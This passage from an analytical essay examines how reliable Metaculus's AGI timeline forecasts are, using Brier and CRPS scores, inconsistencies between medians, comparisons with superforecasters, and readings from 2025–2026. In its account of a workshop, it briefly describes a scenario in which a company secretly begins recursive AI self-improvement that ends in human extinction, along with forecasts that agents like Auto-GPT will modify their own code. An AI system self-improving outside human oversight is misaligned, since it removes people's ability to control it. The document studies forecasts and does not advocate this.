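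Readers of the medians should know about this conflict of interest, because early AGI dates help an organisation that campaigns for urgent action. But Aguirre had little power over the dates, since any forecast of his own would be one among hundreds. As the presumed author of the weak-AGI question, he would have a say in any dispute over its resolution, but that doesn't explain why the median fell. His institute also had the chance to cite the median and did not.

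### The AI Pathways workshop

Metaculus and FLI did work together openly that spring. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) describes a two-day event for about 20 people, a mix of Metaculus's professional forecasters and specialists in AI and AI policy. The organisers wrote four scenarios for the world in 2030. Participants looked for developments that would make each one more likely, and forecast how policies might change those odds.

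| Event | Median forecast |
| --- | --- |
| US limits on computing capacity by 2027 | 15% |
| Compulsory reporting of large training runs by 2026 | 15% |
| US–China treaty on transparency about large training runs by 2030 | 16% |
| Joint commitment by three of the largest laboratories to constrain development or deployment before 2027 | 50% |
| A for-profit company develops the first transformative AI | 70% |
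| "Moderate" AI catastrophe by 2030 | 80% |
| AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity by 2030 | 2% |

The 80% is less frightening than it looks, because a catastrophe counted as moderate if it led a head of state, or certain senior ministers and officials, from one of the UN Security Council's five permanent members to express concern in public. Participants thought a moderate catastrophe would make regulation more likely, giving US computing restrictions by 2025 a 30% chance after one and a 10% chance without one.

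Participants saw the most promise in restricting APIs, the interfaces through which other software calls a model. Programs such as Auto-GPT already used APIs to let a language model work through a task in a loop, and participants worried that such a program might improve its own code. They put the chance of this at 90% without restrictions and 67% with them, but gave the restrictions only a 7% chance of becoming policy by 2027. If these estimates are right, a campaign that raised that 7% to 17% would lower the chance of self-improvement by 2.3 percentage points. Questions drew only five or six answers on average, and Aldred warned against treating the numbers as fully authoritative.

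The strong-AGI question appears in this work only as a plot device in the scenario "Crash on Takeoff". There, it resolves in 2026 after a year-long training run, a company secretly begins recursive self-improvement in 2028, and humanity is extinct by 2030. Participants gave a far smaller catastrophe a 2% chance, which implies that they thought this ending very unlikely.

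## How far could these medians be trusted?

By spring 2023, Metaculus forecasters had beaten simple guesswork on questions about AI, though by less than on other subjects. That record was weak evidence that their AGI forecasts were accurate, because almost all of it came from questions that ran for months rather than decades.

### The charge of "near chance"

Guy Raveh complained under Leong's post that the AGI forecasts "aren't more reliable than chance". Some evidence for this had appeared on the same forum earlier that day, 24 March 2023. *Exploring Metaculus' community predictions* (Grilo, 2023) reported Brier scores from Metaculus's own track record page. A Brier score is the mean squared error of yes-or-no forecasts, so 0 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The community prediction averaged 0.126 across the whole site but 0.237 in the category "artificial intelligence",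 which Grilo called close to random.

These averages cover the whole time a question was open, including the last weeks, when the answer is often almost certain. A reader asked how accurate the forecasts were further in advance, and Grilo posted the figures.

| Time before resolution | AI questions scored | Community Brier, AI | All questions scored | Community Brier, all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
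| At resolution | 46 | 0.198 | 1,710 | 0.092 |
| 1 month | 40 | 0.205 | 1,463 | 0.112 |
| 6 months | 21 | 0.240 | 777 | 0.127 |
| 1 year | 13 | 0.254 | 334 | 0.145 |
| 3 years | 1 | 0.292 | 57 | 0.133 |
| 5 years | – | – | 8 | 0.278 |

A year ahead, the community prediction on AI questions did slightly worse than always predicting 50%. But that result is based on 13 questions, and the Metaculus Prediction, a separate aggregate that gave more weight to forecasters with good records, scored 0.107 on the same 13.

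Metaculus answered with an analysis by three of its staff, Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred. They objected that Grilo's category included only some of the site's AI questions, and pooled four categories instead.

| Resolved AI questions | Community prediction | Metaculus Prediction | Naive guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | 0.207 | 0.182 | 0.25 |
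| 88 numerical or date questions (CRPS) | 0.096 | 0.103 | 0.172 |

The second measure, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), treats a forecast curve as a series of yes-or-no forecasts ("by 2030?", "by 2031?" and so on) and averages their Brier scores. The naive guess in that row spreads the probability evenly over the question's range.

Mühlbacher and colleagues pointed out that a perfectly calibrated forecaster, whose 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time, can expect a score of 0.21 on those forecasts. In their simulation, a perfectly calibrated crowd would have scored worse than the community's 0.207 on these 64 questions nearly a quarter of the time. The scores therefore can't show whether the community was well calibrated, and Metaculus did not claim that it was. Metaculus had the stronger argument about whether 0.207 was "near chance", but that score is still closer to a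 coin flip's than to the site's average of 0.126.

A month later, Grilo tried a tougher baseline, based on how often earlier questions in a category had resolved "yes". According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023), the forecasts on AI questions scored 0.160 and the baseline 0.248. The forecasts' advantage over the baseline was again smaller for AI than for the average category.

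### Scores on dates and numbers

The answers to the AGI questions are dates, so the CRPS results are more relevant to them. The community prediction also scored slightly better than the Metaculus Prediction on this measure, which removes the concern that quoting it means using the less accurate of the two.

Beating an even spread is easy, though. On a question that runs from 2020 to 2200, an even spread has its median in 2110, and Gabriel Mukobi had told Raveh that Metaculus was obviously better than that. For a forecast that puts everything on one date, the CRPS is the size of the miss as a share of the range. On an evenly divided scale of 180 years, a score of 0.096 would mean missing by about 17 years, so forecasters could match their average score on the strong-AGI question and still be wrong by more than a decade.

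In the comments, Metaculus acknowledged that the community had been overconfident on the AI questions of this type where its forecasts were worst. If forecasters made the same mistake about AGI, they gave too little weight to very early and very late dates. Another commenter asked for the data because Metaculus had an obvious interest in the result. Metaculus pointed to its public interface and offered to share the code.

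Prieto (2023) examined forecasts made with prize money at stake in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, where Prieto worked, commissioned 111 questions in 2019, and 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. Prieto scored the Metaculus Prediction when each question closed, using a logarithmic score on which higher is better and a forecast that spreads probability evenly across the possible answers gets 0. The average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical and date questions on the site. About 70% of the forecasts beat the even spread.

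Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Prieto saw a possible pattern, that AI improves surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its wider effects lag behind, but doubted it, partly because some of the indicators had little to do with AI. The computing questions, for example, included the world's top 500 supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

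The finding on benchmarks would suggest that the AGI medians were too late, at least for the exam-like criteria. It is less relevant to the video game, the model car and the Turing tests, which somebody has to set up and run.

### From two years to ten

Prieto found no strong evidence that forecasts were less accurate on questions lasting about two years than on those lasting under a year. In March 2023 the strong-AGI median was about ten years away, and no AI question on Metaculus had tested a forecast nearly that far ahead. The questions that could be scored were also the ones that resolved early, which tend to be about small, regular events such as the next benchmark record.

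Calibration can only be measured across many forecasts. If a well-calibrated crowd gives each of a hundred separate events a 50% chance, about half should happen. AGI will arrive once, if at all, and the forecast dates for weak and strong AGI depend on many of the same facts, so an error in one is likely to appear in the other. Mühlbacher and colleagues accepted that a good record across AI questions does not guarantee an accurate forecast on any particular one.

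Grilo also tested whether forecasts that move a lot are less accurate, which matters here because the AGI medians had just moved by years. People who update correctly should, on average, shift their forecasts only as much as the news reduces their uncertainty. Across 33 AI questions, movement beyond that amount correlated with worse scores (0.36, p = 0.04). But Grilo ran 17 correlations on those questions, and about one in twenty would be that significant by chance. The forecaster Charles Dillon added that surprising news makes a question harder almost by definition, however well people respond to it.

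### Forty-two months to superintelligence

In the LessWrong thread under Leong's post, Christopher King noticed that the AGI forecasts did not fit with a third Metaculus forecast. The community predicted that 42.6 months, or about three and a half years, would pass between the first weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI.

On the day of Leong's post, the two AGI medians were nearly eight years apart. Adding 42.6 months to the weak-AGI median of around mid-2025 puts superintelligence around the end of 2028. That is more than four years before the strong-AGI median, although any superintelligence should be able to pass the strong-AGI tests.

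The first reply King received was "Difference in criteria." King answered, correctly in substance, that under those criteria strong AGI should still arrive no later than superintelligence. The third question requires an AI that can do any task humans could do in 2021 as well as the best humans could, and building a model car is such a task. The strong-AGI question also requires a public announcement, so a secret superintelligence could come first, but it would have to stay secret for four years to explain the numbers.

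Another explanation is that different people answered the questions. In October 2025 the superintelligence question had 332 forecasters, while the two AGI questions had about 1,700 and 1,800. The smaller group may well expect faster progress than the rest. This would explain the mismatch, but readers would still have two incompatible forecasts from one website and no rule for choosing between them.

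There is also a statistical reply: the difference between two medians need not equal the median difference. Take three equally likely futures.

| Future | Weak AGI | Strong AGI | Years between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2024 | 2050 | 26 |
| B | 2025 | 2028 | 3 |
| C | 2030 | 2033 | 3 |
| Median | 2025 | 2033 | 3 |

In this example, the medians can be eight years apart while the typical gap is only three years because the earliest weak AGI comes with the longest wait for strong AGI. That could happen if a developer passed the weak tests early with methods that were no use for robotics. But if slow progress delays both events and lengthens the gap between them, the difference between the medians equals the typical gap, and forecasts that give different figures for the two contradict each other. This second case seems more natural, so the statistical effect probably explains only part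 of the four years.

The mismatch has since shrunk. The figures below come from the page for Anthony's weak-AGI question as it stood in late October 2025 and from a Metaculus list of AI questions about a year later.

| Date read | Between weak and strong medians | Weak AGI to superintelligence | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023 | Nearly 8 years | 42.6 months | About 50 months |
| Late October 2025 | 68 months | 32.8 months | 35 months |
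| About October 2026 | 38 months | 28.1 months | 10 months |

Most of the improvement came from the strong-AGI median moving closer to the weak-AGI median. Forecasters who expected a short gap between weak and strong AGI needed to change their views very little.

### Other forecasters, later and earlier

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had subject experts and superforecasters, people with a proven record on shorter-range questions, try to persuade one another. The superforecasters' median for "advanced AI" was 2060, according to Hadshar. Their question resembled Metaculus's strong-AGI question. Its requirements included a unified system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test and answer questions expertly across many fields. Metaculus's strong-AGI median was 2040 when the tournament closed on 31 October 2022. Because the tests were so similar, most of the 20-year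 difference must come from the people who answered.

The superforecasters were even more sceptical on another question, giving about a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed. Because the question depends on one man's judgement, the low number partly reflects doubt that he would say AGI existed even if it did.

In January 2023, Samotsvety, the small forecasting team that Epoch AI had trusted most, gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030. It counted a system as AGI if it could pass an adversarial Turing test against a very capable person who could consult experts. This definition did not require a robot. Metaculus's strong-AGI question, which does require one, had stood at 29% by 2030 three months earlier. Because the two groups of forecasters overlapped, their agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

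The superforecasters had a proven record, but Hadshar noted that there was little evidence that their accuracy carried over to technical subjects such as AI, long-range questions or unprecedented events. They also disagreed with the tournament's experts more about AI than about anything else, and usually gave the lower estimates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. That is a reason to give the superforecasters' 2060 date less weight against the earlier ones, though 18 months of progress cannot confirm any particular AGI date.

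### Who forecasts, and what the tests leave out

People who forecast AGI in their spare time are probably more excited or worried about it than most, which may bias their forecasts towards early dates. Adding more forecasters of the same kind would not correct that bias. In Prieto's data, accuracy did not improve with the number of forecasters in the range from 25 to 100.

In the crowd's defence, people who follow a field closely also know more about it, and Todd's comparison suggests that being further from AI was no advantage. Selection is a good reason to read the medians as the opinion of an informed and interested group, but we can't use it to work out how many years to add to them.

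The criteria could be both too easy and too strict as a test of AI's economic impact. If David Mathers was right that a system could pass the tests without being able to automate all labour or research, its announcement might change little in the economy. An AI could also take over much of the work people do at computers while the question stayed open because no robot could build a model car. These problems push the date in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

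Precise tests make it possible to score forecasts. If the question asked when AI would "transform the economy", forecasters would argue for years about whether it had happened. But the precision also means that the median is a forecast for a narrower question than most readers have in mind.

Forecasters may have the broader question in mind too. In late 2026, the "key factors" listed under the strong-AGI question on Metaculus included reliable AI agents, funding, regulation, electricity supply and a war over Taiwan. None mentioned robots. Users suggest the factors, and some are jokes, such as one on the weak-AGI page about an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna, so the list is only a rough guide to what forecasters think.

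### The questions in 2025 and 2026

The weak-AGI medians from spring 2023 fell in 2025 and January 2026, and those dates passed without a resolution. One miss proves little, because a median has an even chance of being too early. The later readings are more informative, and include a strong-AGI reading in a copy of the question kept by Longterm Wiki, a reference site.

| Date read | Weak-AGI median | Strong-AGI median | Source |
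| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony |
| 15 March 2026 | – | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| Mid-2026 | 23 June 2028 | – | Metaculus |
| About October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | Metaculus |
| Late 2026 | – | 15 April 2030 | Metaculus |

When Leong looked in March 2023, the median forecast put weak AGI a little over two years away. The gap was just under two years in July 2025, and about two years in both October 2025 and mid-2026. From July 2025 to mid-2026, the forecast date moved later about as fast as time passed, and it then moved more than nine months earlier. The strong-AGI median, by contrast, moved about three years earlier between October 2025 and late 2026.

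Neither question had resolved by late 2026. If Todd is right that AI progressed faster than almost everyone expected, the weak-AGI question is probably still open because of its tests rather than slow progress. A trader on the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the unified-system rule. Both still look like obstacles, since a developer has little commercial reason to test its best general model on a 1984 video game under the question's conditions. The Turing test is also awkward to apply because the Loebner contest has ended, as is the SAT limit because of the secrecy around training data.

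A credible statement from a developer could settle either question without any of these demonstrations, but in October 2025 forecasters gave only a 1% chance that a major laboratory would claim that year that it had developed AGI. The date that counts is when a system was first publicly described, so the weak-AGI question could also eventually resolve to a model already on sale.

For strong AGI, the model car task is the most obvious obstacle. An analysis from the time of OpenAI's GPT-4o, excerpted on Longterm Wiki, describes it as a test of general robotic capability. Better scores on the knowledge and programming benchmarks do not help with this task, and a laboratory that works only on software would need a robot to attempt it.
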